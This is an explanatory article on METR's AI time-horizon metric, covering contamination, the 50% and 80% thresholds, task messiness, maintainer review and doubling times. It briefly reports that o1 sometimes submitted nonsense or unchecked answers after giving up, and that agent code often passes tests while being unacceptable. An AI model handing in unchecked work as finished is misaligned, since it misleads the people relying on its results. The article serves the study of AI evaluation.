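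METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems, which fits Anthropic's denial that it had trained on them. However, comparing scores on public and private tasks can only detect training on the public tasks themselves. If a company trained a model on thousands of new cybersecurity contests, the model's scores would rise on both METR's public and private contests, and the comparison would show nothing unusual.

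### Why a task that can be scored can also be used for training

Many companies now train models with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A developer needs instructions, starting files and a scoring program to build such a task, and METR needs the same to build a test. Any automatically scored task can therefore become training material, and companies can produce similar ones in large numbers.

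Kwa concludes from this that, to avoid any overestimate of performance on real work, METR would have to build more realistic scored tasks than the companies use in training, even though the companies have far more reason to invest in them. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

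A model trained this way on thousands of scored programming tasks may really be better at programming, without any cheating, but the training can still make its horizon a worse proxy for other work. Suppose an agent's horizon doubles every four months on tasks a program can score, and every seven months on tasks it can't. After two years, the ratio of the first horizon to the second will have grown about sixfold, even if every measurement was accurate.

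Publishing the horizon as a target could add to this effect, because companies gain prestige from ranking high on METR's chart. *How to game the METR plot* does not accuse any company of training for the chart and says they probably have other reasons to focus on these skills. Coding and cybersecurity are valuable products. The result is much the same for a forecaster, since the horizon rises fastest on the skills where companies put the most effort.

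### What this means for question writers

A forecast of METR's horizon covers software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. To apply it to another field, a forecaster needs evidence that longer tasks in that field are harder for AI, an estimate of the gap between that field's horizon and METR's, and a growth rate for that field's horizon. For computer use, METR has published rough figures for the gap and the growth rate, but it left for future work whether longer tasks are harder for AI. If they are, a forecaster can loosely estimate the lag. A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would reach a given horizon 21 to 27 months after software does. At seven months per doubling, it would take 37 to 47 months.

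If the growth rates differ, other work won't trail software by a fixed delay. At the rates METR found, the horizon for driving doubles in 20 months, while a software horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, so the ratio of the software horizon to the driving horizon grows 16-fold.

Question writers should also check which tasks lie near their threshold. On TH1, whether a model passed three hours depended heavily on cybersecurity contests, and whether it passed eight hours depended on machine-learning research problems. Neither result is much evidence of how well a model does ordinary programming. METR does not hold the mix of subjects fixed when it enlarges the suite, so a question that stays open through a change may measure different skills afterward.

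Whether AI can do a whole job may depend more on its weakest necessary skill than on its average skill. METR makes this point about AI research, saying that the date of its automation is likely to depend on the last skills that AI acquires. If a web developer's work includes an hour of checking pages by eye, a 40-hour horizon on text-based coding tasks doesn't show that an agent can do the job alone. A forecaster interested in that job would do better to write a question about web development itself, with people judging the finished sites, and to use METR's horizon only as background evidence.

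## Does it matter whether the threshold is 50 or 80 percent?

Even on the software work that METR tests, an agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which several forecasting questions use for resolution. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Both grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%.

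### Why METR headlines 50%

METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* When a suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of an agent's horizon, a small error in the fitted curve's slope barely moves the point where the curve crosses 50%, but it does move the point where the curve crosses 80%. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought", which METR added to check that the trend didn't depend on the choice of 50%.

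People who use AI often need a higher success rate than either 50% or 80%. Ho (2025) argued in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that real tasks often require 95% or higher, with self-driving cars as the classic example. Ho gave this as one reason AI had automated so little hour-long work even though the best agent's horizon was then about an hour. Kwa says the required rate is 98% or more for some work where reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect.

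### How METR gets from one horizon to the other

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same success curve as the 50% horizon, h. If P is 0.8, the exponential term in the formula must equal 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter. Taking natural logarithms gives:

b (log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4

Solving for t gives the task length at which the agent should succeed 80% of the time:

80% horizon = h × 2^(−(ln 4)/b)

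Since ln 4 is about 1.386, the 80% horizon is 1.386/b doublings below the 50% horizon. For any other success rate p, ln(p/(1 − p)) replaces ln 4. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to the thread *tdko's Shortform*. The 50% horizon is therefore 5.5 times the 80% horizon, a gap of 2.45 doublings, so b is 1.386/2.45, or about 0.57.

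METR fits h and b to all of GPT-5's runs and calculates the 80% horizon from those two numbers, so it isn't an independent measurement of which tasks GPT-5 completed four times out of five. As a result, a change in performance at one end of the suite can move the 80% horizon in an unexpected direction.

An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. If a new version improves only on long tasks, the refitted curve might have a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.5. The predicted success rate on 16-hour tasks would then rise from 23% to 30%, but the 80% horizon would fall to 44 minutes. Kwa warns that improvements on tasks near the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon in this way.

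Better results on easy tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon while raising its 80% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell by a quarter, but its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The March correction also lowered the strongest models' 50% horizons and raised their 80% horizons.

A new model's improvement can look quite different at the two thresholds. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon rose from 12 hours to at least 16, a factor of at least 1.3. The 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to 186, a factor of about 2.7.

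Some of that difference may be noise in the estimated slopes. METR found that giving every model the same slope predicted results on held-out task families better than fitting a separate slope to each. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so it ranks models in the same order and doubles at the same rate. The founding paper's similar doubling times for the two horizons show that slopes had not changed much over time, but they are not two separate confirmations of the trend.

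### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simpler link between the two horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then declines with task length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

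P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This pattern would arise if long tasks were chains of small steps that all had to go right and agents rarely recovered from mistakes.

The half-life model has no slope to estimate, so the ratio between the two horizons is fixed. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. This gives 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's estimates of 25 and 15 minutes.

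Taken at face value, the gap means that GPT-5 fails short tasks more often than a constant risk would predict. The half-life model predicts 88% success on 25-minute tasks, while METR's estimate is 80%. But evidence from one model is weak. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes Ord's prediction of 44 minutes. METR also calculated the 25-minute figure before the March correction, which generally raised 80% horizons. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted the public data and got a steeper slope for GPT-5, which makes the 80% horizon about 0.29 of the 50% horizon. With a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 39 minutes, close to Ord's prediction.

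In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the idea that an agent's risk of failure is constant during a task and concluded that it falls as the task goes on. A reanalysis that fitted Weibull curves to METR's data persuaded Ord. A Weibull curve allows the risk to change during a task. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 if the risk is constant and less than 1 if the risk falls. Every model's k was significantly below 1, and most were around 0.6.

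Ord mentioned another explanation in a footnote to the original paper, which is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon across all the tasks is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 instead of 0.32. The risk of failure stays constant within each task, but it appears to fall because successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier group.

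Zhao proved that a horizon curve of METR's type cannot rule out a risk of failure that rises during a task, however precisely METR measures the curve. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the risk is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long, because the agent has to work without failing for the same total number of minutes. If the risk falls during a task, the chance that both runs succeed should equal the success rate on a single task more than twice as long.

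Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling risk. The results suggested a rising risk for the five strongest models on TH1 and for most of the strongest models on TH1.1, but for none of the latter when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Even a clear result could mean either that the risk rises during a task or that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. To distinguish between these explanations, METR would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths.

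*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes an alternative to the half-life model, treating a task's length like a chess player's rating. In the simplest version, an agent's chance of completing a task is h/(h + t), where h is the agent's 50% horizon and t is the task's length. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 34 minutes for GPT-5. This model fits METR's data about as well as the half-life model does without assuming that tasks are chains of steps, so a good fit is little evidence about why agents fail.

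### How the choice of curve changes both horizons

In METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices, the statistician Alexander Barry tests 11 alternatives to the standard curve. His main concern was that failures on easy tasks flatten the standard curve, which makes the 80% horizon too short. When the curve is fitted, each failure adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the predicted chance of failing. The penalty is 0.7 for a failure that the curve gave a 50% chance, and 6.9 for one that it gave a 0.1% chance. A flatter curve reduces these large penalties by giving failures on easy tasks a higher predicted chance.

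METR's standard curve probably exaggerates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. One of Barry's alternatives caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, which makes a failure on an easy task less improbable under the model. Another uses a curve that approaches 100% much more slowly, and a third takes the average success rate on tasks within a factor of two of a given length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the published 50% horizon is about ten times the 80% horizon, but removing the failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes reduces the ratio to about four to one.

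Errors in the human completion times probably make the 80% horizon too short as well. If METR lists a long task as a short one, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a short task. Barry's rough correction would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%. But in another check, leaving out the public tasks lowered the 80% horizons of most recent models.

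Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss distinguished between a task of average difficulty for its length and a randomly chosen task of that length. When a model already usually succeeds on tasks of average difficulty, an unusually hard task lowers the overall success rate by more than an unusually easy one can raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen ones.

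METR researchers replied in the comments that they fit their curve to easy and hard tasks together, so its 80% horizon is already closer to the figure for a random task. Moss accepted that METR was not estimating success on average tasks, but still doubted that its figure represented random ones. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. That is plausible, since 29% of the task lengths in TH1.1 are estimates. On balance, METR's 80% horizons are more likely to be too short than ten times too long.

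### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

The table shows the time horizons that three curves imply for GPT-5 at higher success rates. All three start from a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The first uses the slope implied by METR's two published figures, and the Weibull curve uses Ord's typical value for k.

| Success rate | METR's curve (b = 0.57) | Half-life model | Weibull curve (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
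| 80% | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 21 min | 6 min |
| 95% | 4 min | 10 min | 2 min |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 min | 7 seconds |

The longest horizon estimate is about twice the shortest at 80%, but about 17 times the shortest at 99%. The slope, b, also matters more at high success rates. On METR's curve, changing b from 0.5 to 0.65 raises GPT-5's 80% horizon from 20 minutes to 31, and its 99% horizon from 14 seconds to about a minute. Ord reports an even larger gap at 99%, where a Weibull curve gives a horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and says it isn't clear from the data which curve is right.

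METR would need a much larger task suite to measure a 99% horizon directly. Kwa estimates that it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, whereas TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. With only 30 tasks in a band, an agent with a true success rate of 97% would have a 40% chance of a perfect score, so METR could easily mistake it for an agent with a 99% success rate. With 300 tasks, a perfect score would be very unlikely.

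Running the same tasks more often would not solve the problem, because an agent tends to get the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Kwa also wants varied tasks because a narrow suite could miss the kind of task that makes an agent fail in real use.

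The suite would also need to be almost free of faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks had broken scoring programs, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. The tasks would have to be very short too, which makes them harder to design and time reliably, according to METR's page of current figures.

### Which threshold to use in a forecast

The best threshold depends on the consequences of a failure. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking an agent's answer takes six minutes and catches every mistake. If the person redoes each failed task, an agent that succeeds half the time saves 24 minutes per task on average, and one that succeeds 80% of the time saves 42. In general, delegating saves time whenever the success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the person would take to do the task. The 50% horizon is therefore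 a reasonable guide for work such as fixing a bug that good automatic tests cover. Easy retries make this horizon somewhat more useful, but only on tasks where the agent's results vary from run to run.

If nobody checks the work, the agent has to be more reliable. Suppose each success saves an hour and each failure loses L hours. Delegating is worthwhile if the success rate is above L/(1 + L). A 50% success rate is enough if a failure loses no more time than a success saves, and 80% is enough if it loses up to four times as much. If a failure loses 49 times as much, the agent has to succeed 98% of the time. Neither of METR's thresholds is adequate for that kind of work, and employers would have to measure the agent's failure rate on their own tasks.

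For a question about the pace of progress, 50% is usually the better choice because it depends less on the shape of the curve. The 80% horizon stays within the suite's range for longer. When METR declared measurements above 16 hours unreliable, the record 80% horizon was only 3 hours 6 minutes. Question writers should still space 80% thresholds more than a factor of two apart, since the choice of curve alone could double the result. Long 80% thresholds also run into the shortage of suitable tasks. At GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons, the eight-hour 80% horizon in Metaculus's question corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 44 hours, well beyond the longest task in TH1.1.

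A forecaster can also convert a date from one threshold to the other. With GPT-5's slope, the 80% horizon reaches a given length 2.45 doublings after the 50% horizon does, which is about ten and a half months at TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days. The record so far roughly fits this. On TH1.1, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes, and nine months after METR first measured GPT-5, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 186 minutes.

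The same calculation for 99% gives a delay of 2.2 years under the half-life model, 2.9 years with METR's curve and 3.7 years with the Weibull curve. All three figures depend on horizons growing equally fast at every success rate. METR expects this to be roughly true, but it can't test this at 99% with the tasks it has.

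## What happens when the tasks are messy?

Every task in TH1 comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. Ordinary work often has neither. A client may not know what they want, a colleague may change the files halfway through, and it may take weeks to find out whether the result was any good. METR calls such features messiness. If messiness lowers AI agents' performance more than people's, a time horizon measured on tidy tasks overstates what agents can do at work.

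Kwa and colleagues suspected this after reading agents' attempts at TH1. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when each test of a guess was costly. In another task, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that identifies it. In 16 of 32 failed runs, OpenAI's o1 gave up partway and submitted either nonsense or an unchecked answer.

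### How METR scored messiness

To test this impression, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 factors that might make real tasks systematically harder than METR's and that they expected to affect agents. Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The table gives half of the factors in simplified form.

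| Factor | A task gets a point if... |
|---|---|
| Irreversible mistakes | a fairly weak newcomer has more than a 20% chance of an early error that permanently lowers their score |
| Limited resource | success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of queries |
| Changing environment | important things change even when the agent does nothing |
| Unclear cause and effect | the agent can't easily tell whether its own actions caused a result |
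| No means of checking | the agent has to do real work to find out whether its answer is right |
| Unstated scoring | missing details about the scoring leave the agent unsure what to do |
| Real-time coordination | the agent has to work with others or manage several processes at once |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

Another factor is whether an agent could follow the instructions to the letter and still produce something useless. For example, if the task is to train a good small language model, a model that meets every stated target but takes a minute to produce each word would be useless. The task gets a point only if the scoring would penalize this.

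The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Some kinds of messiness are rare or absent in the suite. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks would have made human baselines more expensive.

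### Messier tasks are harder at the same length

Agents did worse on messier HCAST tasks than task length alone would predict. Each point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. For a task at an agent's 50% horizon, with a typical slope of 0.6, that has the same effect as making the task about 1.45 times as long.

The true penalty may be smaller. Kwa and colleagues chose factors they thought troubled the models of the time, and they warn that this probably exaggerates the link between messiness and failure. They also expect adjustments based on the score to work less well for much older or newer models. The score weights every factor equally, so lacking an answer-checker counts as much as facing an opponent that exploits every mistake.

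Messiness can even hurt people more than agents. One HCAST task asks for a fact from "the AR report", a document somewhere in a set of folders. METR made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and leaving the report's name out of the question. Baseliners took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was actually called the ARA report, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. METR would list the messier version as more than twice as long, so human times already include part of the effect of messiness, and the eight-point penalty is in addition to that.

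### Did agents improve as fast on messier tasks?

A forecaster needs to know whether the penalty changes over time. Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a messier and a cleaner group and compared models released from 2023 to 2025. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Performance on the messier tasks showed no sign of a plateau.

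This supports the trend less than it seems to, because the messier group was messy only relative to the other tasks. None of its roughly 50 tasks was nearly as messy as writing a research paper. The suite also has very few short tasks with high messiness scores, so the messier tasks under an hour were mostly only mildly messy. Since no task involves other agents, the comparison doesn't measure whether AI is getting better at working with them.

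Equal gains in percentage points can also reflect unequal growth in horizons. With a slope of 0.6, a 40-point gain in the success rate on tasks of a given length takes 4.6 doublings of the horizon if it runs from 55% to 95%, but only three if it runs from 20% to 60%. The two groups could therefore show similar gains even if the horizon had doubled a third fewer times on the messier one.

In the same data, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, argues that METR should have made this its headline result because those tasks are the most realistic. The figure is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-hour horizon can competently do an hour of ordinary work. However, the messier tasks also tended to be longer, which explains part of the low score. A low success rate in early 2025 also doesn't show that progress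 on messy work is slower.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

All these tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison couldn't show what happens when people judge the work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) graded the same agent-written code both ways. METR took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had already resolved them in 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the maintainers' tests. METR ran those tests on the agent's code, then judged by hand whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work.

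The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR's curve predicts about 44% for a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, so the core programming seems to have been no harder than in HCAST. But when METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, none was acceptable as it stood. The table shows what was wrong with them.

| Fault | 11 that failed the tests | 4 that passed the tests |
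|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle code | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Every submission had at least three of the five faults. Except for errors in the main function, the faults were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to bring a passing submission up to standard, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed for the whole job.

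Both projects are mature and have strict rules, and many companies would accept code with less thorough documentation. The result for code that passes the tests also rests on only four submissions. If reviewers would accept half of such code, they would still reject four submissions in a row one time in 16. The reviewers were METR staff, and they knew an agent had written the code.

### What maintainers reject

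METR (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses in a larger study that used the open-source issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 solutions to 95 issues, written by GPT-5 and four Claude models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these solutions, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR included the other 31, which covered 27 issues, to check whether the tests reject good work, and found that they had done so for only one issue.

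The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

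Even after this adjustment, the maintainers rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some solutions did not properly fix the issue, some broke other code, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix changed as models improved:

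- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which passing code did not solve the problem.
- With Claude Opus 4, many solutions that would have failed the tests became working code of poor quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

METR does not conclude that agents can't meet maintainers' standards. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after getting comments, and better instructions might prevent many of the faults. But a maintainer who explains what to fix is doing part of the work, so the result without feedback is more relevant to a forecast of what agents can do unaided.

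How much the time horizon shrinks depends heavily on the share of passing solutions that maintainers accept. If they accept 70% at every task length, an agent must pass the tests 71% of the time to have half its work accepted, which makes its 50% horizon 2.9 times shorter at a slope of 0.6. If they accept 60%, the horizon is 6.4 times shorter. If they accept only half, the agent has no 50% horizon, because even with perfect test results it would have no more than half its work accepted. A forecaster therefore can't turn METR's result into a single discount on the published horizon.

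The study also found that the adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly with newer models than the test score did. The table shows the size of the difference.

| Sample | Difference, in points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Without GPT-5 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |

METR calls this weak evidence of slower improvement, and it may be even weaker than that. The overall difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, and more than half of it disappears without GPT-5, the only model that did not have the best SWE-bench score when it came out. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. Without the adjustment for strictness, the overall difference is 15.5 points and clearly significant, but that comparison understates the agents' improvement. If maintainers reject about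 a third of good solutions, the raw acceptance rate can rise only about two thirds as fast as the quality of the work.

### Work that only people can judge

Even a maintainer reviewing code has an issue to check it against, but for its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that mainly require deciding what would be good. Kinniment and colleagues were studying abilities that matter for automating AI research, which constantly requires such decisions. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

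The models had still improved at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can just clear the bar and still not be worth running. Over roughly the same year, the longest published 50% horizon grew about eightfold. We can't tell whether the models' judgement improved as fast, because the ratings aren't on a numerical scale.

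METR is cautious about these results too. There are only a few judgement tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

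### A fixed penalty or slower growth?

Messiness might shorten horizons by a constant factor, so that agents reach each level on messy work some months after they reach it on clean work. Or horizons on messy work might grow more slowly, so that the gap keeps widening. For example, an agent might have a 40-hour horizon on clean tasks, doubling every four months, and a four-hour horizon on messy ones. If the tenfold gap stays constant, the messy horizon reaches 40 hours in about 13 months. If the messy horizon doubles only every eight months, it reaches 40 hours in about 27 months, and the clean horizon is by then 100 times as long.

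The founding paper's figures allow a rough estimate of a fixed penalty for messiness. Writing a research paper would score about 6 to 12 points higher on messiness than METR's average task. If each point makes a task effectively 1.45 times as long, the horizon for such work is about 9 to 86 times shorter than METR's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a delay of roughly one to two years. This estimate assumes that the penalty per point holds far beyond the messiest task that METR scored.

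Agents made similar gains on messier and cleaner tasks, and code quality improved from one Claude model to the next. Both findings support the idea that messiness imposes a fixed penalty. After the 2025 study, METR thought agents might be improving at documentation and similar goals about as fast as at core programming, but from a lower starting point. The gap could shrink if language models become good enough at judging subjective work to provide training rewards for it.

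The best argument for slower growth on messy tasks is that companies can train models most easily on tasks with checkable answers. Naam also finds that horizons on OpenAI's own research tasks have grown more slowly than METR's extrapolated trend. Reviewers may also accept a smaller share of long pieces of work, which have more places for something to go wrong. If maintainers rejected more than half of test-passing solutions to jobs longer than a day, an agent's 50% horizon under their review could not exceed a day, however well it did on tests.

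METR's two review studies offer weak evidence that AI solutions that pass the tests are less likely to be accepted when the job is larger. In the 2026 study, the original human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, and maintainers accepted about half of the AI solutions that passed. In the 2025 study, the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, and reviewers accepted none of the four AI solutions that passed. But the studies used different projects, reviewers and standards, so the size of the job may not explain the difference.

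The fixed penalty fits the evidence slightly better for work about as messy as METR's own tasks. There is too little evidence on much messier work to favour either reading, so forecasters should give substantial weight to both.

One reader of Witkin's article replied that critics should predict exactly how far METR's results will fail to generalise. To test the two readings, researchers could start with clean and messy versions of the same jobs, ranging in length from a few minutes to several days. They would have to time people on both versions, since messiness slows people too. They could then run models from the past two years on every pair and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If the ratio of the clean horizon to the messy one stays the same from the oldest model to the newest, messiness is a fixed penalty, but if the ratio grows, progress on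 messy work is slower. Using older models avoids a wait of years for a trend, as long as developers still make those models available.

The researchers would need to choose the messy features before seeing results. If they picked tasks because today's models fail them, later models would seem to catch up unusually fast. They would also need tasks with a wide range of difficulty. On a benchmark such as SWE-bench, the best models' test scores are already high and have little room to rise, so the gap between those scores and maintainers' decisions could shrink even if progress on quality had slowed.

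Grading would be a small part of the effort, at least for short tasks. When METR tested agents on issues from its own code, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each attempt, so scoring 1,000 attempts would take less than 60 hours. Contractors took more than twice as long and agreed with one another much less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the 9.6 points a year in the SWE-bench study, METR would need about two and a half times as many reviews as it collected for that study.

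## How solid are claims about the doubling time?

A forecaster converts a gap between two horizons into a delay in months by multiplying the number of doublings in the gap by the doubling time. METR has published doubling times from under three months to about seven, depending mostly on which years and tasks it included.

### How METR fits a doubling time

METR fits a straight line by least squares to the logarithms of models' 50% horizons against their release dates, much as the AI 2026 Forecasting Survey does. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per day, so a slope of 0.00483 means one doubling every 207 days.

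METR fits the line only to models that set a record at release, which excludes models that are cheaper or faster but weaker, as Rein explained in the AXRP interview. This rule probably makes the line slightly steeper, because a model is more likely to set a record if METR overestimates its horizon, and the errors have grown as the suite has run short of hard tasks.

The line also rests on few models (17 for TH1 and 11 for TH1.1, by METR's count in January 2026), so the estimated doubling time depends on which model the line starts from. On TH1.1, the GPT-4 versions of March and November 2023 had almost the same horizon, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes two years after the November version. A line from the March version to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 5.0 months, while starting from the November version gives 3.8. METR's fit to all 11 models gives 4.3.

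### From seven months to under four

The table shows METR's estimates in days and months.

| Models released | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 166 to 240 days |
| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162 to 223 days |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129 to 211 days |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107 to 161 days |
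| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days (3.6 months) | – |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days (2.9 months) | – |
| November 2026 update | TH2 | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 months |

On TH1, starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by almost half. Switching to TH1.1 shortens it by another fifth. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. This equals the TH1 figure for models since 2024 and is longer than the TH1.1 figure for the same period, so it is not a sign that growth sped up during 2026.

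Rein recalled that the first version of the chart, which METR's Ben West made in December 2024 using only that year's models, already showed the faster trend, with a doubling time of four months. METR then added older models and got seven months. In the founding paper, Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 lay significantly above the long-run line (p = 0.006), which might mean that growth had been faster since 2024. Rein's best guess, with very low confidence, was that horizons were now on the four-month trend and still growing exponentially. He also called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to parts of a series with only 10 or 15 points.

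Estimates for short periods change a lot. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. Five months later, METR estimated 109 days for the two years together on the same suite, which is shorter than either earlier figure. The newer estimate included several models from the autumn of 2025, and the two calculations may also have used different methods.

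*WeirdML time horizons* offers a rough check by applying METR's approach to a separate benchmark of machine-learning tasks, and it finds a doubling time of about five months. Language models estimated how long the tasks take humans, and the author's own estimates for three tasks suggest that the models' estimates were much too high. Such an error distorts the horizons more than the trend, so the result supports a doubling time well below seven months, but it doesn't settle whether the figure is closer to three months or five.

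### What the choice does to a forecast

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The table projects that horizon 13 months ahead, to December 2026, at different doubling times. The last column gives the date when the horizon would reach 200 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in December 2026 | 200 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 17 hours | January 2029 |
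| 4.9 months | 5.5 times | 30 hours | February 2028 |
| 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 39 hours | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 59 hours | July 2027 |
| 2.1 months | 52 times | 352 hours | November 2026 |

The calculation for the first row is 4.82 × 2^(13/7), or about 17. After only 13 months, the forecasts based on doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months differ by a factor of 3.4.

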